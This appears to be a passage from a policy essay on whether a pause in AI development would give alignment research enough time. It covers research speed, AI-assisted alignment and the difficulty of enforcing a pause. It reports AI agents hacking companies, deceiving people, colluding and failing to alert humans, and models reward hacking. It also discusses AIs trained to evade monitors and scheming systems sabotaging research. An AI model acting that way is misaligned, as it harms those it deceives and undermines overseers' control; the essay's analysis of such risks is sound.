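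Trammell is writing about research in general and AI research in particular, and says that the size of the effect has "barely been studied". His argument makes it hard to believe that *S*, the serial part, is zero. But it also applies to research that makes AI more capable. If serial steps slow that research, the climb from human level to superintelligence will take longer and alignment researchers will have more time. Soares therefore needs the stronger claim that alignment research is *more* serial than capabilities research. The years since 2013 lend this some support, because developers made AI far more capable without first understanding how it works, much as Yudkowsky feared. The two camps disagree about whether developers can also align AI without understanding it.

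### Why researchers may not "stack"

In 2023 Soares gave a second reason to doubt that a bigger field would progress faster. He wrote that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people would not finish in about a quarter of the time. His evidence was that Yudkowsky and Christiano each had a research programme and neither sped up the other, and that John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy later each set off in a new direction too. Soares had tried a few ways of getting such people to lead research in the same direction, and failed. He allowed that good assistants and support staff might make such a researcher about twice as fast.

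The space of possible approaches to alignment is very large. Few people have an intuition that guides them through it, and their intuitions lead them to different approaches. If every approach would take exactly 30 years to succeed, starting ten of them would give the answer no sooner than starting one.

Several readers objected to the word "exactly". If approaches vary in length, starting more of them raises the chance that one is short. Suppose each takes 30 years on average but is equally likely to succeed in any given year, however long it has been running. The first of *n* independent approaches then succeeds after 30/*n* years on average, the same speedup as dividing the work on one approach perfectly among *n* teams. Another reader pointed out that Soares is still right if every approach needs some minimum time. If the minimum is 15 years and each approach takes a further 15 on average,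 which varies by luck, then with ten approaches the first success comes after 15 + 15/10 = 16.5 years on average, still more than the minimum. The calculation also assumes that the approaches fail independently and that all of them would eventually work, and Soares's critics were unsure of that.

Habit may also be part of why alignment researchers fail to build on each other's work. One commenter blamed the culture of the online alignment community, where inventing your own framework is more fun and wins more approval than extending someone else's. Academic journals seldom publish reinventions of known work, which pushes researchers to build on it instead. If so, better incentives could make the field progress faster than it did in 2023.

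Soares's claim is also hard to test, because it covers only people with the vision to push in a promising direction, and not incremental work that is unlikely to change the overall situation. Teams do build on each other's results when they study the same models, as Anthropic and UK AISI did with Mythos 5, but Soares could call all of that incremental. There is some independent sign of crowding. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, Irving thinks alignment researchers inside AI companies face diminishing returns and should move to government or independent nonprofits.

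### How long the pause would have to be

The test given earlier for whether a pause is long enough, *T* ≥ *S*/*k*, left out the parallel work, which takes time too. A fuller version is

*T* = *S*/*s* + *P*/*n*.

*T* is now the length of the shortest pause that would be enough. *S* is the number of years the serial research would take at today's speed, and *P* is the number of years the parallel research would take with today's staff. The serial steps go *s* times as fast as they do today, and the field has *n* times as many staff.

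As an illustration, let *S* and *P* both be 15 years, so the research takes 30 years at today's speed and staffing. Ten times the staff would cut the parallel part to 1.5 years but would not shorten the serial part, so *T* would be 16.5 years. A hundred times the staff would save only about another 16 months.

A five-year pause with ten times the staff leaves 3.5 years for the serial steps, which would have to run about 4.3 times as fast as they do now (15/3.5). The support that Soares thinks could double a leading researcher's speed would give *s* = 2 and a total of nine years. A larger speed-up would probably have to come from AI systems. A six-month pause is too short at any value of *s*, because the parallel part alone takes 1.5 years. Six months could be enough only with more than 30 times today's staff as well as faster serial steps.

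The next table keeps the parallel part at 1.5 years and varies the other two quantities. All the figures are illustrative.

| Serial research needed (*S*) | Pause needed if *s* = 1 | If *s* = 4 | If *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.5 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 15 years | 16.5 years | 5.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 30 years | 31.5 years | 9.0 years | 4.5 years |

Five years is more than enough if only two years of serial work remain, even with no speed-up. If 30 years remain, the serial steps must go more than eight times as fast.

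The formula is pessimistic in assuming that the parallel and serial work never overlap. If they can run at the same time, as in Soares's toy model, the total is the longer of the two. With *S* and *P* at 15 and ten times the staff, that is 15 years, and the work would need to go only three times as fast to fit into a five-year pause. The formula is also optimistic in treating *n* as the increase in staff, when it should measure the increase in useful work. If ten times the people got through only three times the work, the parallel part would take five years and could fill the whole pause.

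A pause doesn't have to cover all of *S*, either, because any serial work finished beforehand reduces what remains. This is why pessimists value every year of delay, including years long before AI reaches human level. But the delay helps only if researchers can do the work before they have human-level systems to study.

### Whether the research needs capable models to study

Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the AI research group EleutherAI, argued in a 2023 essay against pausing AI that alignment researchers could make little progress during a pause. She wrote that nobody gets a complicated system right the first time, so researchers need to try things on real models, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would have limited them to testing ideas on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, or on something weaker, and she thought GPT-4 was already about as aligned as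 it could be.

Her evidence was the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. She thought very little of this work helped, and that some of it did harm by spreading misleading ideas. She contrasted it with later work, such as methods for training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible mistakes would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

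Others shared part of this view. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of the 2023 debate, accepted that a six-month pause would give some extra time for alignment, but called it a poor way to get that time because the research benefits from experiments on advanced models. An interpretability researcher who joined the discussion under Belrose's essay said they would take one year of current progress over ten years of the research done before 2018. If that is even roughly right, a calendar year is worth much more at some stages than at others, and it is a mistake to add up serial years as though they were all alike.

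Other commenters thought that Belrose had concluded too much from the early record. Very few people worked on alignment before 2020, so slow progress then is weak evidence of what a large field could do. MIRI's failure doesn't show that newer methods will succeed, since the problem could be too hard for both. Belrose had also cited a review by Rohin Shah as evidence that a theory-led programme, in which AI systems learn what people want by assisting them, had become mostly irrelevant. Shah replied that this was not his view, and that the research centre behind the programme had done much of the early work on training AI with human feedback, which Belrose counted among the field's successes.

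The strongest reply granted that early alignment research may well have been less useful than later research, but argued that this was probably because nobody then knew what kind of system advanced AI would be. By 2023 most people expected it to come from large neural networks, and researchers had some to work on. Freezing capabilities would not take that knowledge away. Researchers also had a long backlog. One commenter thought GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, and another noted that interpretability researchers were still struggling with models no bigger than GPT-2, which was four years old. Belrose replied that she expected considerably worse research, not a literal return to pure theory.

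Events since then have strengthened her point that researchers learn things from better models that they could not have learned from worse ones. GPT-4 was far from able to run attacks like those of Mythos 5, so researchers could hardly have learned from it that a model may recognise a harm and go ahead anyway. The experiments with training on ethical advice also needed real models. Results with modern systems have made some people much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

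Transformer disagrees with them and argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Both men changed their minds before the attacks of summer 2026. Those attacks gave researchers plenty of new behaviour to study, but little evidence that studying it leads quickly to understanding. Anthropic had the model, the data and strong reasons to investigate, but found no single cause for Mythos 5's recklessness.

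Better models have not removed the need for theory either. According to Reed, Irving thinks that experiments on the best current models can only approximate superintelligence from below. Researchers who study a system that people can still check need an argument for why their findings will hold in one that people can't. Developing that argument is the sort of work Soares expects to be serial. Irving wants to use theory alongside experiments, so he does not accept Belrose's view that theory without capable models mostly produces mistakes.

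Belrose's objection was stronger against a halt in 2023 than it is against one now. A halt in December 2026 would leave researchers with models that can break into companies and deceive strangers, and with a backlog that has grown since GPT-4. Some questions may still need a human-level system, and for those an early halt would only postpone the work. But this doesn't justify a short late pause. If the serial steps can't begin until human-level AI exists, all of *S* has to fit inside the pause. Someone who believes that alignment needs many years of serial work, and that this work needs human-level models, should want a late pause that lasts decades.

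### Whether anyone knows how many years it would take

Soares's 25 years comes from a toy model, and the 30 years in his post on stacking is also a toy figure. He says even 25 years feels fast to him for the kind of rethinking he expects. The commenter who said new fields take 30 to 40 years to mature thought in 2023 that alignment needed at least another 25 to 35 years. A reader of the same post asked whether anyone had tried to estimate what share of the total research is serial, and got no reply.

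*Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most...*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the camps by a ratio. It divides the years humanity would need to build human-level AI and be confident of its safety by the years needed to build it as the world is now. The essay puts the machine-learning researchers who dismiss the problem at about 1, the leading AI companies at 1.1 to 1.5, and many people at MIRI and similar places at 2 or more, with some chance of a much higher figure. If human-level AI were five years away, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.5 would mean six months to two and a half years of extra time, and a ratio of 2 would mean five extra years. These ratios are one writer's readings of other people's views, and they cover all the work, not just the serial part, so they are closer to *T* than to *S*.

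Moderates' estimates come mostly from plans. Kokotajlo's estimate of a few years assumes a vast number of aligned AI researchers, and the AI Futures Project chose Plan A's date of 2040 for a scenario rather than deriving it from a list of research steps. At the low end, Garriga-Alonso's view implies that hardly any speculative research is still needed. At the high end, a commenter in a discussion of Yudkowsky's views thought it would be natural to spend a thousand years on research when the whole future is at stake.

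So informed people's estimates range from almost nothing to several decades or more, and nobody has reached one by listing the steps and timing them. The essay with the ratios describes much of this uncertainty as "Knightian", an economist's term for uncertainty that can't be given reliable probabilities. That undercuts any confident claim that five years is too short or promise that it is enough. Some advocates of a pause think that five years might reduce the risk substantially or might not be enough, and that governments should therefore prepare for a long pause. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A similarly lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved, so it does not depend on knowing *S* in advance, provided that the governments involved are willing to keep waiting.

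## Whether AI systems could do the missing research during a pause

The moderates plan to leave most of this research to AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably be too short if only people did the work. He hopes a pause could succeed because AI systems could do the research, thinking faster than people and running in enormous numbers. Pessimists reply that systems able to do such work would be too dangerous to rely on, or that nobody could tell whether their answers were right.

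### How AI could fit more research into the same years

The AIs' speed matters more than their numbers, because a researcher who thinks faster also finishes the serial steps sooner. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would need three months to finish one of the 25-year pieces in Soares's toy model. A billion of these AIs, the number Kokotajlo imagines, would put in 100 billion researcher-years every calendar year. Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A on a similar scale, with tens of billions of researcher-years going into alignment.

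Not every step would go 100 times as fast. Experiments take as long as the hardware needs, and people can't read and judge results any faster than they do now. If a fraction *f* of the serial work still goes at today's speed and AIs do the rest 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up is

*s* = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/100).

With *f* at 10%, the research goes about nine times as fast as today. At 25% it goes almost four times as fast, and at 50% only about twice as fast. The earlier example of a five-year pause with 15 years of serial work needed a speed-up of about 4.3, so *f* could be no more than about 22%. Making the AIs even faster would hardly help, because *s* can't exceed 1/*f* even if they think instantly. People could lower *f* by checking less of the work, but that would be safe only if the AIs were trustworthy.

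### Getting the first trustworthy systems

Alexander calls this "a sort of bootstraps problem", because the AIs would have to start work on alignment before anyone had shown they were safe. Kokotajlo would therefore begin by assuming they are misaligned. AIs from several companies would watch everything each AI does, and other AIs would be trained to slip past these monitors, exposing weaknesses to fix. He thinks this can work for human-level tasks, because a human expert can still say what the right behaviour would have been.

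Researchers would then change how they train the systems, see how the behaviour changes, and use interpretability to find out why. Some of this is routine work that companies neglect when racing each other. Kokotajlo thinks they often train on programming tasks that nobody can solve in the intended way, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. With more time, they could remove those tasks. They could also keep building models that reason in readable text, even if a more opaque design were several times as efficient. He expects that a couple of years and a huge investment would produce "non-robustly virtuous" AIs. They would be strongly averse to lying and would work honestly at their tasks, though nobody could guarantee this in situations the tests had not covered.

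Those AIs would do the hard part of the research. They might design systems that are transparent from the start, perhaps not neural networks, and develop the mathematics to prove things about them. A trusted system could also design its successor, which would design the next, in what Kokotajlo calls a chain of trust. He admits that there may be no robust solution, but thinks there probably is one.

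This plan is attractive mainly because it needs only a modest success at the start. Alexander describes today's AIs as slightly misaligned but still easy to get useful work from. He suggests that misalignment may get worse gradually, as AIs act more independently, scheme more coherently and meet stranger situations, so top-expert-level systems might still be cooperative enough to help. "Slightly" understates the misalignment of models that broke into companies that same summer, although people were also getting a great deal of useful work out of them.

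According to Kokotajlo, MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail before there is an honest AI workforce, because decision-makers will approve AIs that only seem aligned. So the camps disagree more about whether anyone could get a billion honest AI researchers, and know they were honest, than about what those researchers could achieve.

This dispute predates Plan A. OpenAI once published an alignment plan that Rob, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for publishing a plan, because doing so makes a company state its crucial assumptions. OpenAI's plan assumed that AI would become useful enough for alignment research before it became too dangerous to use.

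### Whether a capable enough researcher would be too dangerous

An AI that could repair the flaws in alignment training would have to understand those flaws well and know how monitors fail, and it could use the same knowledge to deceive its developers. Some human researchers also have this knowledge, but unlike an AI, they can't be run as a billion copies.

AI abilities are uneven, which makes this problem worse. If conceptual research is among the last things AI gets good at, the systems that can do it will already be far better than people at hacking and at building more capable AI. An earlier pause would be safer, but the AIs available then might write code and run experiments without supplying the ideas that Soares thinks are missing.

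Moderates can answer that an AI doesn't need much freedom to do research. It can work inside a guarded data centre and produce only text, which prevents many kinds of direct harm. But the text is useful only if people act on it. In alignment research, they would use it to decide how to train the next model, and guarding the data centre wouldn't prevent the harm from following bad advice.

Much useful safety work needs no new concepts, and current models already do some of it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face investigation. The risk that the model was misleading the investigators was acceptable in a report on a past event, but a similar risk would be much harder to accept when deciding whether to build superintelligence.

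### Why the results are hard to check

When an AI proposes a way to make models more capable, developers can try it and see whether test scores rise. It is harder to check a claim that some method will keep a superintelligence honest, because no superintelligence exists yet and a weaker system that passes the tests may be hiding something. Kokotajlo makes a similar point when he explains why alignment will take more than a few months. Some failures become obvious only when it is too late to correct them, so researchers lack a quick and reliable way to learn from their mistakes, however fast they work.

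An honest AI could be wrong, and a scheming one could do harm without proposing anything suspicious, for example by leaving out the experiment that would have exposed a flaw. UK AISI's reassuring results on sabotage came from coding assistants, and sabotage is probably easier to spot in code than in a theoretical argument.

Using AIs to check one another helps if they make different mistakes. If five AI reviewers each miss half of all flaws, only about 3% of flaws get past all five when their mistakes are independent, but half do when they all miss the same flaws. Reviewers from different companies are less likely to miss the same flaws, but those companies use similar methods and train on much of the same text. AIs may also side with one another, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

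A chain of trust can fail at any link. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing good aims on to the next, ten handovers in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Kokotajlo hopes that each generation would be better than the last in every way, which would improve the odds as the chain went on. The odds could also get worse, since a subtly misaligned system might pass on its flaws and hide them better.

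Some checks don't require anyone to trust the AIs. Under Plan A, developers would deliberately build some misaligned models, under tight security, to see what they do. They could also ask AI systems doing safety research to find the flaws in these models. Developers could then score the answers against the flaws they had planted, which would test the AIs' skill fairly well and their honesty to some extent. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and success with human-level models would not show that the method works on a superintelligence.

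### What AI research help is worth so far

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), by mid-August agents in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, either because the agents are bad at it or because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

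A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents succeed without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

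The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People can usually test whether code works, so the 25% figure doesn't fit the simple theory that AI is good at whatever is easy to measure.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher's use of them, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in the November report, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest bills at $23,000 a day. But this spending doesn't show how much the agents speed up research.

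METR tried to find that out at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. On the central estimate, AI help alone would have made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. That is well short of the 4.3 in the example above, but METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

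The estimate is also about capabilities, and alignment research may gain less. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can be an automated alignment researcher too. But in the same September report, it says that it cannot assume alignment progress will keep up, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### Whether AI helps capabilities more than alignment

Pessimists have a general reason to expect AI systems to help more with capability research than with alignment research. AI companies get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This method works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Capability research has more tasks that a computer can check, while alignment research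 seems to have more tasks where success is hard to measure.

METR's November results mostly fit this picture. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

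The same models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of safety research, so this was close to a direct test of whether AI can do alignment research. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

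Outside testing of these skills is still limited. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on open-ended research and conceptual argument before its release, but had access to the model for only ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

This kind of imbalance does the most damage in a race. Under Plan C, rivals would use AI to speed up capability research while the leader used it for alignment. A treaty that restricted capability research would remove much of this problem, and AI would then only need to speed up alignment research enough to finish it during the pause. The treaty would not change which systems were available when the pause began, though, and those systems might be excellent at programming but have poor judgement.

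### What the theorems of 2026 change

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can contribute ideas as well as labour. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

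In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard it is to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Many other results in computer science depended on that assumption. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

These results badly weaken the claim that deep conceptual work needs a person to think for years, since people had failed for decades to solve some of the problems. Anyone who now says that AI can't find the missing ideas in alignment needs a reason specific to alignment.

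Some research is a good candidate for AI systems to do during a pause, such as proving theorems in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. A computer can check a Lean proof one step at a time, so an AI can make thousands of failed attempts and people can easily discard them. People don't need to trust the AI, because a valid proof from a scheming system is still valid. Most alignment research has no comparable way to check results. Mathematicians had also stated their problems precisely before AI systems worked on them, whereas Soares thinks alignment researchers still lack the concepts to do so.

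Some of the AI proofs also relied heavily on earlier human thinking. Five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined. But in their paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), they said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the proof.

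Moderates hope to turn part of alignment into mathematics, so that a proof checker could confirm, for example, that a system meets a formal definition of honesty. The checker could not confirm that the definition matches what people mean by honesty, or that the mathematical model accurately describes the real machine. People would have to judge both, or rely on AIs whose judgement on these questions is still worse than theirs.

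### Why Soares expects wrong answers

In his objection to Plan A, reprinted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares says he thinks the honest conclusion of the research would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that humanity should "back off". Part of his objection is that he expects people to keep going anyway.

His short reply doesn't explain how people and AIs would come to agree on a wrong answer, but it's easy to imagine. If AIs produce a thousand wrong alignment proposals, and each has a 1% chance of convincing the reviewers, about ten will convince them. The more proposals AIs write, the more convincing mistakes there will be. The reviewers would also be working for governments and companies that had waited years for permission to continue, and an AI trained on human approval may learn to say what its users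 want to hear.

The objection is weaker if Soares is wrong about modern methods, because some of the thousand proposals might then be right. His prediction about people could still come true, but the consequences would be less harmful.

OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack gives some support to each side. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, so people do sometimes act on a warning. On 7 August it restricted work on another model, Astra, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so total training and experimentation hardly changed. The company was also responding to an attack and to signs of a concrete ability, which are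 much harder to dismiss than a theoretical argument that the whole approach is unsafe.

Moderates can point out that Plan A would require two governments to agree before AI went beyond top-expert level, rather than leaving the decision to one company. Companies would also publish their research, so critics could look for mistakes. When Rodriguez suggested that some people would still not feel confident at the end of the process, Kokotajlo called that "entirely reasonable" and said the pause could then go on. Soares himself can imagine people taking the exit to Plan S, if they were especially competent and lucky.

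### Results that could change minds

Pessimists would have more reason for hope if AIs developed a theory of alignment that made surprising predictions that proved correct. Suppose the theory correctly predicted which kinds of training would carry over to new situations, and did so for several models that nobody had trained yet. AI would then have made conceptual progress without a proof checker. MIRI could still object that none of those models was clever enough to fool the researchers, so the result would be stronger evidence if somebody else had secretly trained a few of the models to try to fool them.

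Another experiment could produce evidence against either camp. Several teams would work on the same hard research problem, with an answer known only to the organisers, and some of the teams' AI assistants would have secret instructions to mislead them. If the misled teams often reached wrong answers and were as confident as the other teams, moderates would have to doubt that people can supervise AI research. If most teams caught the sabotage, pessimists would lose part of their case, at least for AIs of that ability. Companies could run this experiment with their current models.

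METR's test of evaluation design is simpler to track. If models reach time horizons of months on checkable tasks and still can't design a useful evaluation, a late pause would start with very capable systems that were bad at the research the pause was meant for. If models begin to produce good evaluations while their time horizons are still short, waiting for somewhat better AI looks more sensible.

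Soares's prediction that people would ignore a warning is harder to test in advance. The best evidence against it would be a company or government giving up a valuable AI project for years because of an argument, before anything had gone wrong.

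## Why a pause begun late may be short

OpenAI paused some of its AI training twice in 2026, for two weeks in August and then, for its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. Alignment may need a much longer pause. If it still takes 15 years of serial research, and AI systems make that research four times as fast, the pause would have to last about five years. Defenders of the objection doubt that any pause begun near human level would last that long. Their reasons concern money, enforcement and rivals, so someone can share their doubt and still think alignment is fairly easy.

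### The money at stake

Human-level AI would be worth far more to its owner than the systems of 2026, because it could do most of the intellectual work that employers now pay people to do. A late pause would therefore begin just when stopping would cost the most. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI already comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days at list prices. A company whose systems could replace such researchers would have a lot of money to spend on lobbying against the pause, and its customers might lobby too.

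Companies would not lose all of that income during a pause, since people could keep using existing systems. They would lose what they expected to earn from the next model, and investors may already have paid for the data centres to train it. They might also earn less from the current model, because rivals would have time to catch up and undercut them. Much of this is also true of a pause today, when AI is already valuable enough for companies to resist stopping, so the argument establishes only that their resistance would grow.

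Money may also distort how developers judge the risk. A developer that carries on might cause a catastrophe, but nobody knows how likely that is. If it stops, it will certainly lose profits, and a rival may cause the catastrophe anyway. People in this position have a strong incentive to decide that the danger is small, and they may read the evidence as selectively as Claude did in its hacking exercises.

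Amodei says that Anthropic has resisted this pressure. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but adds that at other times it doesn't. Even a company willing to give up part of its lead might refuse to go years without its next model.

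### Small teams and secret projects

Better AI could make a pause harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify a halt because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. At present it also takes many skilled people, any of whom might report a secret project. Once AI can do AI research, one person with access to the latest model might do work that used to take a team of PhDs. Inspectors couldn't count on the AI to report the project either, since none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human.

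A secret project would also need fewer chips as algorithms improved. If, to pick a hypothetical rate, the computing power needed to build a dangerous system halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 300 in five years. Scher and colleagues say that models trained with a given amount of computing become rapidly more capable over time. They add that the longer governments wait for an agreement, the more likely it is that chips will have spread too widely to monitor, or that the supply of new ones will no longer depend on a few bottlenecks.

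Better AI would help inspectors too, for example by sifting records of chip sales and electricity use. Lifland expects it to produce technologies that make a deal more stable, though he isn't confident because AI progress could also be destabilising.

A long pause could also make cheating more rewarding, a problem Forethought calls "dry tinder". Under Plan A, companies would keep accumulating computing power and studying new algorithms. They would have to publish the algorithms, and a consortium would ban the use of any it judged too dangerous. A cheater could then start using all the banned algorithms at once. Forethought thinks that a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, and that more and more companies and countries would be able to try as the 2030s went on.

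One reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that anyone could hold AI at top-expert level for long, and expects superintelligence within a few years once millions of such AIs are at work. This forecast seems too pessimistic if a treaty bans those AIs from doing capability research and inspectors can enforce the ban, but it is probably right if they can't.

### A society that is already changing

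AI that replaces human labour and works faster for less money would change the economy and politics in ways nobody can foresee. Anyone who plans now to pause at that point assumes that governments will still be able to carry out the plan. They may be, but they could also be dealing with mass unemployment or depending on AI for their own administration and defence. A treaty that takes years to negotiate is poorly suited to a period when the facts change every few months.

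The same upheaval might make a pause easier, as some advocates of an early halt concede. Many people already dislike AI. If it starts taking their jobs, they will dislike it much more, and their anger could outweigh the financial interests opposed to a pause. Political will has often come from visible harm rather than forecasts, so there is serious reason to think a late pause could last longer than its critics expect.

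Two things make job losses a less reliable source of public pressure for a pause. AI could automate AI research inside the companies that build it before it displaces many workers elsewhere. Voters who lose their jobs may also demand compensation or limits on where employers can use AI, which governments could grant without slowing the training of more capable systems.

Some people think the willingness to pause is limited and should be saved for when it matters most. They also argue that an American slowdown without a binding international agreement would only narrow the American lead, leaving less room to stop later. Saving willingness makes sense if each pause reduces it. But an early pause might leave behind inspectors, laws and working relations between governments, which would make a second pause easier. OpenAI's two pauses are too few and too short to settle which effect is larger.

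### How much lead there is to burn

A developer can safely pause alone only until its rivals catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, the pause would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These estimates cover the time needed to reach the current frontier, and it is unclear how much longer the rival would then need to build superintelligence.

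A single company has less time for a pause than its country does, because its closest rivals are usually in the same country. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to use. CA23 believes that Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then finish the intelligence explosion. The essay calls this strategy deeply flawed but credits it with being one of very few fully worked-out plans for making the world safe.

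Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the general plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The companies that care most about alignment first race to widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

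Each of these steps requires judging something that is hard to observe. The leader has to recognise the dangerous point before passing it, even though a model may behave well in every test. It also has to know how far behind its rivals are, which they keep secret. If a company with a one-month lead misjudges either by a month, it has no time to pause. The lead also disappears overnight if someone steals the leader's model.

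A six-month pause would be too short for the research in the earlier example, even if it were perfectly timed. Using up the lead makes most sense to someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved and needs only a short final round of testing and repair, with help from the newest models. It offers very little if, as others think, the basic ideas are still missing.

### Whether to keep that option open

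In October 2026 Scott Alexander defended the plan as a fallback in a post called *Against SURA*. SURA is his acronym for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies and countries should stop building dangerous AI even if they expect others to continue, and that worried employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander uses "Plan A" for any plan that works toward a global pause and "Plan C" for everything else, so his labels cover more than the AI Futures Project's do.

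He thinks a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival has to come from Plan C. Under that plan, it matters a great deal whether the leaders of the top companies care about alignment. If the careful companies stop and their careful employees leave, the race goes on without them. Some activities that raise the chance of a global pause may therefore reduce the chance of surviving without one.

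Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably won't happen. But he thinks reasonable forms of stopping would, on balance, probably also help Plan C, and he is unsure how likely alignment would be to fail under that plan. If alignment has almost no chance under Plan C, there is little reason to protect that option.

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version that Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, one leading company stops all its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, and moves the staff to alignment and products. It says publicly that it would like other companies to join and to help define the pause more strictly. If the others don't stop, it resumes training.

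A company can start such a pause quickly because it can define it in terms of its own teams and projects. Twenty companies and several governments would need to agree on a definition before they could start together. Irving also disputes the idea that companies will more readily promise to pause on the condition that others do too. To keep that promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies seldom do. His own plan has the same difficulty, but only after the company has paused. It would then need to judge whether its rivals had really stopped before it decided to resume.

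A company that is six months ahead and tries a one-month pause risks a sixth of its lead, which seems a modest risk for a chance of starting a general halt. A company less than a month ahead would risk its whole lead by trying the same thing. Alexander's worry is therefore strongest where leads are smallest, but a company with such a small lead also has hardly any of it to save for a later pause.

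Buterin objects to the plan because every developer can reason the same way. He reads it as claiming that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good ones, and that we should therefore build it first. He draws on an old essay by Alexander, which contrasts logical argument, a weapon that works better for people who are right, with violence, which works equally well for anyone. Racing is like violence in this respect, because each developer that thinks itself the most careful has the same reason to speed up. If they all do, none gains a lead and the dangerous point arrives sooner.

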